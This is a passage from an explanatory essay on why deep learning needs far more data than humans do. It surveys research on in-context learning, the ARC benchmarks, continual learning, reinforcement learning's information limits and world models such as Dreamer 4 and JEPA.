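The theory has to explain how fixed instincts can respond to ideas that played no part in their evolution. Suppose a baby is born with a reflex to flinch at small, dark things moving quickly toward it. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the flinch from other brain activity. Once the child knows what spiders are, the thought of a spider helps predict the flinch, so hearing "there's a spider on your back" can trigger the same reaction. The genes need to specify only the reflex and the predictor, which fits the genome's limited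 capacity.

Marblestone offers three kinds of evidence. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory puts the built-in instructions. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came closer to an older bird's song, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different parts of a learning center.

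This is good evidence that brains have many specialized teaching signals, but not that those signals explain a gap of a thousandfold or more. The signals could mainly help an animal learn the right things, such as how to find food and a mate, without reducing the number of examples it needs. Marblestone acknowledges that language models learned language without social instincts, and he doesn't strongly claim that they can't reach AGI.

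The strongest evidence for the theory in AI comes from curiosity. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* cites Agent57, a DeepMind system that got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It was the first to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a set, including some where random play almost never finds a reward. Curiosity helped it find the rewards, but it still learned very slowly by human standards. It needed nearly 80 billion frames to beat the benchmark on every game, or more than 40 years of play at 60 frames a second.

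Copying evolution's other rewards could also be hard, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find them. If Marblestone is right, the wide reading of scaling could still be true, since gradient descent can optimize richer objectives. A direct test would be to train two identical networks on the same amount of experience, one with a simple objective and the other with a set of rewards copied from an animal.

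### Could one gaming computer train a human-level AI?

Byrnes agrees with Marblestone about how the brain sets its goals, but mostly attributes the brain's learning ability to an algorithm that nobody has discovered. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he calls this algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and argues that language models lack it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as about 100 million similar units that start out nearly random. Humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to this brain design.

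He guesses that this algorithm would need only about one consumer gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. The guess rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does:

1. The brain sends at most about 10^14 signals through its connections each second. At one operation per signal, a gaming card from 2023 could keep up.
2. People store at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which also fits on such a card.
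3. In 2023, Byrnes therefore gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed.

Training an AI takes more computation than running one. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that training would take one-thousandth of the computation companies used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and one-thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. One gaming card doing 10^14 operations a second would need more than six years. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100 data-center chips in practice, which would need about three weeks at full speed.

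I find the memory figure the most doubtful. The upper bound for the brain's connections is 60 terabytes, nearly 5,000 times that figure and more than any gaming card could hold. Byrnes thinks most of that capacity doesn't hold distinct learned information. That's possible, but nobody has measured it.

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* objects that learning from less data usually takes more computation. The Slowrun's largest data saving is an example. The post accepts that the core of intelligence may be simple, but predicts that training will need at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer GPU. It suggests that brains get more out of each experience by replaying it and imagining alternatives.

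In the comments, Byrnes replied that his estimate depends mainly on the brain's computing power and only a little on how much data people need. He also doubted that hidden rehearsal explains much, because people don't take in anything new while replaying a memory, and he didn't find it plausible that the brain unconsciously runs rehearsals at much higher speed. The data gap therefore matters less to his case, which then depends on uncertain estimates of what neurons compute.

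Another objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes answered in 2025 that a million-dollar prize hadn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, and that some simple ideas take a long time to find. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. This doesn't refute his answer, but it weakens another of his replies, that language models would remain ordinary research tools and wouldn't discover the new algorithm themselves. The 3-SAT algorithm that a Claude model found without human help also weakens that reply.

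Some commenters thought that the first working version of brain-like learning would still need a data center. One argued that researchers would probably first find a version 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and combine it with language models. Another said that because evolution works in small steps, the brain's method may consist of perhaps 20 separate innovations, each useful by itself. Byrnes replied that a version without all the essential parts wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do. He added that AI researchers already know the parts that would be easy to borrow, such as learning from prediction errors.

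That reply makes Byrnes's hypothesis hard to test. He expects the new method to look unimpressive until superintelligence is perhaps 30 person-years of work away, or less. If he is right, we should see no promising prototype until very late, but we would also see none if the algorithm didn't exist.

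## Can a trained model learn new things quickly?

Many people who expect scaling to work answer the data gap by granting that pretraining is slow but arguing that it produces a model that learns quickly from its input. If they are right, gradient descent has already produced a new learning algorithm, so nobody needs to invent one. It would also be misleading to compare trillions of pretraining tokens with a human childhood. Their argument depends on how well the model handles unfamiliar material and whether it can keep what it learns.

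### How can a model learn without changing its parameters?

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg and colleagues (2022) studied in-context learning on a problem with a known best method. They trained a transformer on prompts made up of example input-output pairs followed by a new input. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and its output was a weighted sum of them. Every prompt used new random weights, so memorizing earlier prompts did not help.

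Without noise, 20 examples are enough to determine 20 weights exactly. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, is the best method for this problem, and the trained transformer did almost as well on rules it had never seen. Training took tens of millions of prompts, but the finished model could learn a new rule from about 20 examples.

A trained model can learn better from a few examples than gradient descent, the method that trained it. When only three of the 20 weights mattered, a transformer trained on such problems roughly matched the Lasso. Plain gradient descent on the same examples would have spread the weight over all 20 inputs.

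One explanation lies in the transformer's attention layers. Attention compares the current item with each earlier one, scores how well they match, and adds up information from the earlier items in proportion to those scores. Suppose a prompt shows that 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 6, then gives the input 4. Gradient descent could fit the rule "output = *w* × input" in one step:

1. Start with *w* = 0, which makes both predictions 0. They are too low by 3 and 6.
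2. The slope of the squared error is −2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = −30.
3. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope changes *w* to 3.
4. The prediction for 4 is 3 × 4 = 12.

An attention layer can get the same answer without calculating *w*. Its match scores are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8. Weighting the earlier outputs by these scores gives 4 × 3 + 8 × 6 = 60, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 12. This is the same sum in a different order, so a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent.

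Von Oswald and colleagues made this case in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022). *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) analyzed which settings work best for linear regression. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the best single layer takes one gradient step, adjusted for how the inputs vary, and each layer in a stack can take one step.

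Researchers disagree about whether large language models learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could learn linear and nonlinear functions this way, but called the role of gradient descent a matter of debate. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that the results on small regression problems don't carry over to real models. Part of its evidence is that the order of the examples affects in-context learning and gradient descent differently.

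*Learning without training* (2025) claims more generally that adding text to the input has the same effect as a small change to the parameters of a later layer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends this to the designs of Llama and Gemma, two families of open models. But the equivalent change is different for every token, so a company can't simply save it to make the model retain what it learned from the text.

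The case for scaling depends less on the exact mechanism than on the fact that ordinary training produced a model that can learn from few examples, at least for the kind of problem it was trained on.

### Where does in-context learning fit among human ways of learning?

Dario Amodei uses this distinction to explain the data gap. He told Patel that people adapt at four speeds: through evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. He places pretraining and RL between evolution and long-term learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning.

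If this is right, a trained model can learn quickly even if pretraining is far less efficient than childhood learning. But the hierarchy is an analogy, and it doesn't explain how people learn so much from so little data. The genome is too small to hold a trained brain, so childhood still has to supply much of the detailed knowledge that a model gets from pretraining. Amodei called the difference in sample efficiency a genuine puzzle and guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

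### Can a model learn a language from one book?

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models material from a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then had them translate new sentences. They scored the translations by how closely the characters matched a reference translation, with 100 for a perfect match. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

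In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read a whole Kalamang grammar book at once, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same book. It was worse than that person at translating Kalamang into English.

Seth Aycock and colleagues then separated the book's translated examples from its explanations of grammar and found that almost all of the benefit came from the examples. A small translation model trained on those examples did about as well as a large model given the book. So the test shows that models could learn from a few thousand examples of an unfamiliar language, but it is poor evidence that they could learn its grammar from an explanation, as a student does.

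### What do the ARC tests measure?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. A high score on a familiar task may only show how much the system practiced. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) therefore uses a different rule for every puzzle and gives only a few examples of each. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, runs competitions on the three versions released so far. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This is stricter than the definition used here, which doesn't require efficient learning.

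The puzzles are meant to need only basic knowledge that everyone has, for example, that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and things fall. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Human results | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule that turns one colored grid into another, from a few examples | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
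| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, but with several rules or steps to combine | At least two people solved every puzzle | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Work out the controls, rules and goal of a game without instructions | At least two of ten people finished every game | 100%, with its reasoning saved between moves |

The human figures for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the model scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The human figures don't mean that a typical person would get everything right. A game could qualify for ARC-AGI-3 even if only two of its ten testers finished it.

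ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant version here because it measures how much experience a solver needs. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of a strong human's action count to the system's. If the human count is 20, a system that takes 40 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

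ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% on the benchmark in September 2026. At its highest reasoning setting, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that even models able to finish the games would need many more actions than people.

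### How much should we read into these scores?

Astra's score depends heavily on what it can remember. It scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a setup that saved its private reasoning between moves and compressed older material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described these settings in July. The Decoder reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the system discarded its reasoning after each action.

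The gap remained in newer models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with saved reasoning and 70.3% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. I think the scores with saved reasoning measure learning better, because people also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard scores show how little models retain when they lose their context.

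Astra needed fewer actions than people did to learn the games, but it used a lot of computation and cost more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished.

Training on similar puzzles could also explain part of the progress. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct color code for ARC puzzles although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. ARC Prize believes that leading models trained on many ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A model that has practiced millions of related rules has less to learn from each new one. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ more from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder, but a company could still create similar games and train on them. ARC Prize also says that the games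 are closed-ended and predictable, unlike much of the real world, and that Astra's score doesn't prove it is AGI.

The human results also depend on past experience. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the puzzles rely on visual ideas such as reflection and gravity, which people learn by looking at the world. A person sees each grid as a picture, while a language model usually receives a string of numbers.

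To test this, Hu and colleagues trained a small image network with 18 million parameters only on ARC puzzles and variations of them. To build in some assumptions about images, they designed the network to treat neighboring cells as related and trained it on grids of different sizes and positions, so that it learned to ignore size and position. For each new puzzle, they also trained it for about 70 seconds on the two to four examples, with flipped, rotated and recolored copies.

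This network solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. Combining several networks raised this to 60.4%, about the average human score on that set. So a system can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without a human-like general learning method. Vakde's small transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card, solved 44% (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). But the same method solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

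Together, these results are evidence that deep learning models can learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. They are weaker evidence about skills that take people months to learn.

### What happens when the context ends?

In-context learning can use only what fits in the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. What the model learns this way does not carry over to the next conversation.

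A million-token window holds about 750,000 words. Patel estimates that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, which would fill the window in a little over three weeks. Six months at work would come to almost 8 million tokens, not counting anything the person saw or did.

Patel's example is his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He said a language model might do a "seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from a transcript, but he had no lasting way to help it improve.

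Amodei replied that a lack of learning on the job doesn't seem to hold back coding agents. Patel suggested that programming is unusual, because the code serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as a sign of how much a model can learn from context. An engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read it and start work. But much of what an experienced editor knows was never written down.

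Amodei also thinks companies can make the context window longer, and called this an engineering problem rather than a research problem. They would have to train on longer inputs and have enough memory to run the model on them. Patel objected that models seemed to get worse as their inputs grew. Models have become better at finding information in long inputs. Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of retrieving eight items from inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. But finding a fact in a long record is easier than learning a skill from it.

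A model can also keep notes outside its context. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try a few actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. The agents scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any parameters on the test games. Notes work well for rules that a model can state, but they would probably work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of timing.

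### Why do companies still train models for each skill?

Patel asked Amodei why companies build so many RL environments (practice settings with scored tasks) if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the aim is generalization.

Garg and colleagues' experiment makes this answer plausible, because their transformer learned quickly only after training on a huge number of different problems. A company might likewise need to train a model in many environments before it can learn to use any new program. Training in common skills is also practical, because millions of customers can then use those skills without each having to supply a manual.

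But neither point fully answers Patel. If models were already good enough at learning in general, a model should reach professional standards on a new tool after reading its manual and practicing a little. Frieder's system learned the test games only through context and notes, but even it used RL-trained parameters in one of its selected entries for each competition. A good test would be to leave one widely used program out of a model's training, then give the model the manual and see how soon it catches up with a model that was trained on the program.

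### Why can't a model just keep training?

The obvious way to make learning last is to keep changing the parameters during use, but new training can erase old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a number, then lost this ability while learning to add two.

A network with two parameters can show the same effect. Its output is *p* × (first input) + *q* × (second input), and *p* and *q* both start at 1. It has already learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Now it trains on a new task, to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0.

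Gradient descent changes only *p*, because the second input is 0 and so *q* has no effect on the answer. Training ends with *p* = 3 and *q* = 1. The model now gets the new task right, but it answers 4 instead of 2 on the old one. Setting *p* = 3 and *q* = −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new data doesn't move *q* toward −1.

Mixing in examples of the old task would fix this, and companies can do that when they retrain a model. It is much harder for a model that has to learn from each day's work, because it would need to train again on a sample of everything it already knows.

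A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024. In one test, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, then another two, and so on for thousands of tasks. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Many of its units had stopped responding to anything, and others had become too similar to one another.

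Dohare and colleagues fixed this by repeatedly resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to small random values. This gave the network fresh units to learn with, and it kept learning well. They concluded that gradient descent alone is not enough for learning that never ends. That contradicts a strict version of the wide reading of scaling, but the change is small, and gradient descent still does nearly all of the learning. The networks were far smaller than today's language models, so it isn't clear how soon a leading model would have the same problem.

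### Which remedies work so far?

One way to reduce forgetting is to limit how many parameters each new fact can change. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tested this in 2025 on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and a large table of memory slots. For each batch of new facts, their method finds the slots that the model uses much more for those facts than for ordinary text, and updates only those slots. After the model learned new trivia facts, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when the researchers updated all the parameters and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on. The model learned about as many new facts with all three methods. However, remembering trivia is simpler than learning a job.

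Self-distillation turns what a model learns in context into a lasting change in its parameters. In early 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used the same model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher is given a worked example in its input. The student writes an answer, and training makes its choice of each token more like the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, its parameters need to change less than if it copied someone else's.

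In tests on skills such as using software tools and answering science questions, this method taught new skills better than ordinary training on examples and caused less forgetting. One model learned three skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method depends on the teacher being good at in-context learning, and it did not help the smallest model tested. This suggests that scaling could help, because models that are better at in-context learning should also be better at teaching themselves. However, learning three skills in a row is still far less than what a person learns over years of work.

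Test-time training updates a model's parameters while it works on a task. Hu and colleagues did this for each ARC puzzle. In late 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues applied it to long documents, using a 3-billion-parameter model. As the model reads, it takes small gradient steps to predict the text better, which stores some of what it has read in its parameters. Earlier training prepares it to benefit from these steps.

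On inputs of 128,000 tokens, their model predicted text about as well as one with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. It was much worse at finding an exact detail in a long document, because it kept only a compressed version of the text. It also started over with each document, so the test doesn't show that it could build up knowledge over months.

Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published in November 2025, has some parts of a network change often to hold recent information and others change slowly to protect older knowledge. Their test model, Hope, averaged 57.2% on a group of language and common-sense tests at 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 52.3% for a standard transformer and 56.8% for Google's earlier Titans design. The gain over Titans is small, and these tests mostly measure ordinary language ability rather than lasting learning.

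All four remedies use gradient descent to store what the model learns. If one of them works at full scale, continual learning will not require replacing gradient descent, although it may require changing when and where a network learns. But the published tests used small models and short sequences of tasks, so they don't show whether a leading model could learn every day for a year.

### Have the leading laboratories solved it?

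In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a "good chance" of solving it within a year or two. He also thought that pretraining, RL and in-context learning might be enough without it. He gave roughly even odds that an AI able to match a video editor with six months' experience would arrive in one to three years.

Most public results since then have come from better memory outside the parameters. OpenAI saves and compresses a model's reasoning, and the best ARC agents keep files. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a leading model that keeps updating its own parameters during ordinary use and retains new skills for months. Amodei's forecast for continual learning still has until February 2028 to come true.

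## Can reinforcement learning and world models get more from experience?

A model that kept learning on the job would have to learn from the results of its own actions, which is what reinforcement learning (RL) is for. But with the RL that companies use on language models, the model learns very little from each attempt. Value functions and world models can extract more. They have greatly reduced how much real practice a system needs in games, but doing the same for robots and cars is harder.

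### How much can one attempt teach?

In RL on reasoning, the model often gets only a pass or a fail at the end of each attempt. How much that result can teach depends on how surprising it is. If the model passes with probability *p*, each result carries this many bits on average:

bits = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A pass-or-fail result gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt, which happens when the model passes half the time. If it passes only 1% of the time, each result gives about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is so predictable.

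Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compares this with pretraining in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Each token of text can teach a model up to 16 bits at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In RL, an attempt at a hard problem often runs to more than 10,000 tokens. At exactly 10,000, the comparison looks like this:

| Chance of passing | Bits per attempt | Pretraining's advantage per token |
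| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 30,000-fold |
| 10% | 0.47 | 64,000-fold |
| 1% | 0.08 | 370,000-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 2.6 million-fold |

For an agent that writes a million tokens before it gets a score, each ratio is 100 times larger.

RL can't replace pretraining because it provides far less information when a model's guesses are rarely right. If a model has one chance in 100,000 of guessing the next word, seeing the right word gives it 16.6 bits of information, but learning whether its guess was right gives it only about 0.0002 bits on average.

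Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either method. Partial credit could also provide more than one bit per attempt. Ord's main concern is that RL mostly improves the skills companies choose to train, whereas pretraining taught models thousands of skills that nobody had planned.

### Can a few bits be enough?

RL works much faster than you would expect from these numbers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a model can improve a lot in as few as ten training steps. If each step used 1,000 attempts, ten steps would provide at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes.

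The essay's explanation, which it labels speculative, is that all of those bits are about success at the task. Most of the information in text is about the exact choice of words, which has little effect on whether an answer is right. If only the number of bits mattered, a model should improve more by copying its own successful attempts token by token than it does with RL. In practice, it improves less.

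A few bits are also more useful when the model already knows most of what it needs. If it has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem, ten bits are enough to identify the best one. The essay acknowledges that RL can't teach something as large as a language from scratch. Companies therefore first train a model on examples of the behavior they want until it succeeds often enough for RL to work. Much of the need for data moves to that earlier phase.

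Ten steps is also a lot of practice by human standards. In the example above, the model makes 10,000 attempts. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes 100 million tokens, roughly as much language as a 13-year-old has heard.

Ord has also estimated that RL training needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain a model gets from using 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the data on RL scaling is limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

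### What does a value function add?

A value function gives feedback before a task ends by estimating how much reward is still to come. Suppose an agent is writing a program, and its value function estimates a 60% chance that the program will pass the final tests. If the agent rewrites a section and the estimate drops to 20%, the drop is evidence that the rewrite was a mistake.

The usual way to train a value function is temporal-difference learning, which Rich Sutton described in 1988. It moves each estimate toward the one that follows:

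new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

With *a* = 0.1 and no reward yet, the estimate for the earlier situation becomes 0.6 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.2 − 0.6) = 0.56. Over many attempts, a failure's effect on the estimates spreads back to the decisions that caused it.

A value function's estimates still depend on the results of earlier attempts, so they help only if lessons from those attempts apply to the new situation. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that value functions speed up learning but don't fix how badly models generalize.

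Value functions have not yet helped language models much. Patel mentioned a possible reason from DeepSeek's work on its R1 model. There may be too many possible lines of reasoning to learn the value of each unfinished one. He added that a programmer can start with a wrong idea, go back and still succeed. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning".

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that simpler methods do better than both value functions and training on stored attempts. It suggests that stored attempts are slightly misleading because an older version of the model made them. A model early in training can still learn from them, but they may damage a model that pretraining has tuned precisely.

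### How does a system practice in a world model?

A pass or fail ignores almost everything that happened during the attempt. A robot that fails to lift a cup has still seen which way the cup slid. A world model learns from such observations, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Training with one takes four steps:

1. **Predict.** A network learns from recordings to predict what the system will observe next, given what it has observed so far and the action it takes. It also learns to predict rewards.
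2. **Imagine.** Starting from a recorded situation, the system chooses an action, and the world model predicts the result. They repeat this to produce an imagined attempt.
3. **Score.** The system adds up the predicted rewards. A value function estimates what would have come after the imagined attempt ends.
4. **Update.** Gradient descent makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the value function expected, and less likely if they turned out worse.

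Many systems then act in the real world, add the results to their recordings and start again.

The main danger is that small prediction errors add up over a long imagined attempt. The system may also learn tricks that work only because the world model is wrong.

### How well does this work in video games?

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a system with a learned world model on 26 Atari games. The system could take 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. Before each move, it searches through several imagined futures. It also reanalyzes old recordings with its latest model to get better training targets.

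EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. Its average was 243% of the human level, on a scale where random play scores zero and the human player scores 100%. But the average hides some very poor results:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Percentage of human level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 1,244% |
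| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

The average for these six games is 458%, although the system did far worse than the person on three of them. Breakout and Demon Attack contribute more than a third of the total across all 26 games. The median of 129% is less distorted, but it doesn't show how badly the system did on its worst games either.

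Rare rewards probably explain the scores on Freeway and Private Eye. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. If a system never gets the chicken across, its world model has no reward to learn from, so imagined practice doesn't help. A person tries to cross because they already know what a road is.

This kind of efficiency may not require a world model. BBF, an earlier method without one, averaged 225% after the same amount of play and scored 25.5 on Freeway. Wang and colleagues point out that BBF uses a larger network and trains more often on each recording. They also found that their system's lead over other methods shrank when every method got more data.

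### Can a system learn without playing at all?

Finding a diamond in Minecraft, a game of exploring and building, takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. The player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a system called DreamerV3 learned to do this from scratch within 100 million steps of live play, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. In the paper's tests, larger versions of DreamerV3 needed less data.

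In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained their system, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, without any live play. First, it learned to predict the video from the players' actions. Then it learned to imitate those actions and to predict when a player would complete a task. Finally, it improved its play by RL inside its own predictions.

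Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 29%. A system built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on far more data, made one in 11%. OpenAI's older VPT system used about 100 times as much video as Dreamer 4 but rarely got beyond making sticks.

Dreamer 4 is therefore good evidence that imagined practice can improve on imitation, but it did not discover the whole plan by itself. The recordings it trained on showed people completing the necessary tasks, and the researchers gave it a sequence of tasks to follow in the test.

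Another result may matter more for learning from ordinary video. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of those hours. The model still got 85% of the benefit of having every action by one measure of image quality, and all of the benefit by another. A future system might learn how the world works from web video, then need only a little data about its own body or controls.

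### Does imagined practice count?

Steven Byrnes objects to treating imagined practice as a solution to the data gap. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, in one case about 40 million times. Byrnes argues that if a later version played only 100 real games and imagined the rest, the total of 40 million games would still be an important fact about how it learns.

The same objection applies to EfficientZero V2. On simulated robot-control tasks, it evaluates 32 imagined states before each action, so 100,000 real actions involve about 3.2 million imagined states.

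A company that trains robots cares about how many real attempts a robot needs, because they take time and break things. A comparison with how efficiently people learn should also count the attempts simulated in the world model, unless people mentally rehearse a similar amount. World models can therefore ease a shortage of real data, but this doesn't show that machines learn as efficiently as people.

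### What is the "era of experience"?

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton want experience to become AI's main source of data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system can't go far beyond people if it learns only from what people wrote or from their opinions of its answers. An AI trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might explain physics in religious terms. People had to make predictions and test them against the world to get past such mistakes.

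They propose agents that learn over months or years instead of starting fresh with each conversation. The agents would act through computers and instruments, and their rewards would come from measurable results. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate. If the user reported being dissatisfied, the system would adjust how it weighs those measurements.

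AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This shows how much a system can learn from its own attempts when checking is fast and reliable.

Most real-world results come more slowly. A health assistant gets one measurement of a user's sleep per night, and many things besides its advice affect that measurement. Silver and Sutton recognize that acting in the real world takes time, and suggest that this may usefully slow AI self-improvement. They expect value functions and world models to help agents learn before the final result is known. Learning earlier seems necessary, because an agent that learned only from whether month-long projects succeeded would get at most one bit of information from each.

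Both men now have companies working on the idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence was valued at $5 billion in September 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its knowledge. If the hypothesis is right, a system like Dreamer 4, which never checks its predictions against live play, can only be a starting point.

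### What does LeCun want to predict?

Yann LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a representation of the next image instead of every pixel. A network called an encoder turns the current image into a list of numbers, and another encoder does the same for the next image. A predictor then predicts the second list from the first and, in some versions, from the action taken. The loss is the difference between the predicted list and the one the second encoder produced.

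A JEPA can ignore details it can't predict. In a video of a car passing a tree, nobody can predict how every leaf will move. A model that predicts pixels is penalized for each leaf it gets wrong, while a JEPA can omit the leaves and keep the car's position.

The encoders could also leave out everything. If both turned every image into a list of zeros, the predictor would always be right but would have learned nothing. JEPA designs prevent this in various ways, such as by requiring the lists to vary across images.

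LeCun criticizes current AI, but his approach has a lot in common with the game-playing systems. EfficientZero V2 also predicts a compact description of the next image and compares it with an encoding of the real one. The main difference is that EfficientZero V2 learns from rewards at the same time, while a JEPA can first learn from video without rewards.

In 2025, Meta researchers tested a JEPA called V-JEPA 2 on robots. They trained it on more than a million hours of web video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could move simple objects with robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of its data. It chose each action by predicting the results of several possible actions and picking the one whose result was closest to a picture of the goal. This supports LeCun's claim that video can reduce the need for robot data, although the tasks, such as moving a cup on a table, were much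 simpler than housework.

Dina reports that LeCun has since raised $1 billion for his company, AMI. His October 2026 study with Randall Balestriero compared how well models represent the world but did not compare their ability to control robots.

### Do robots and cars pass the test?

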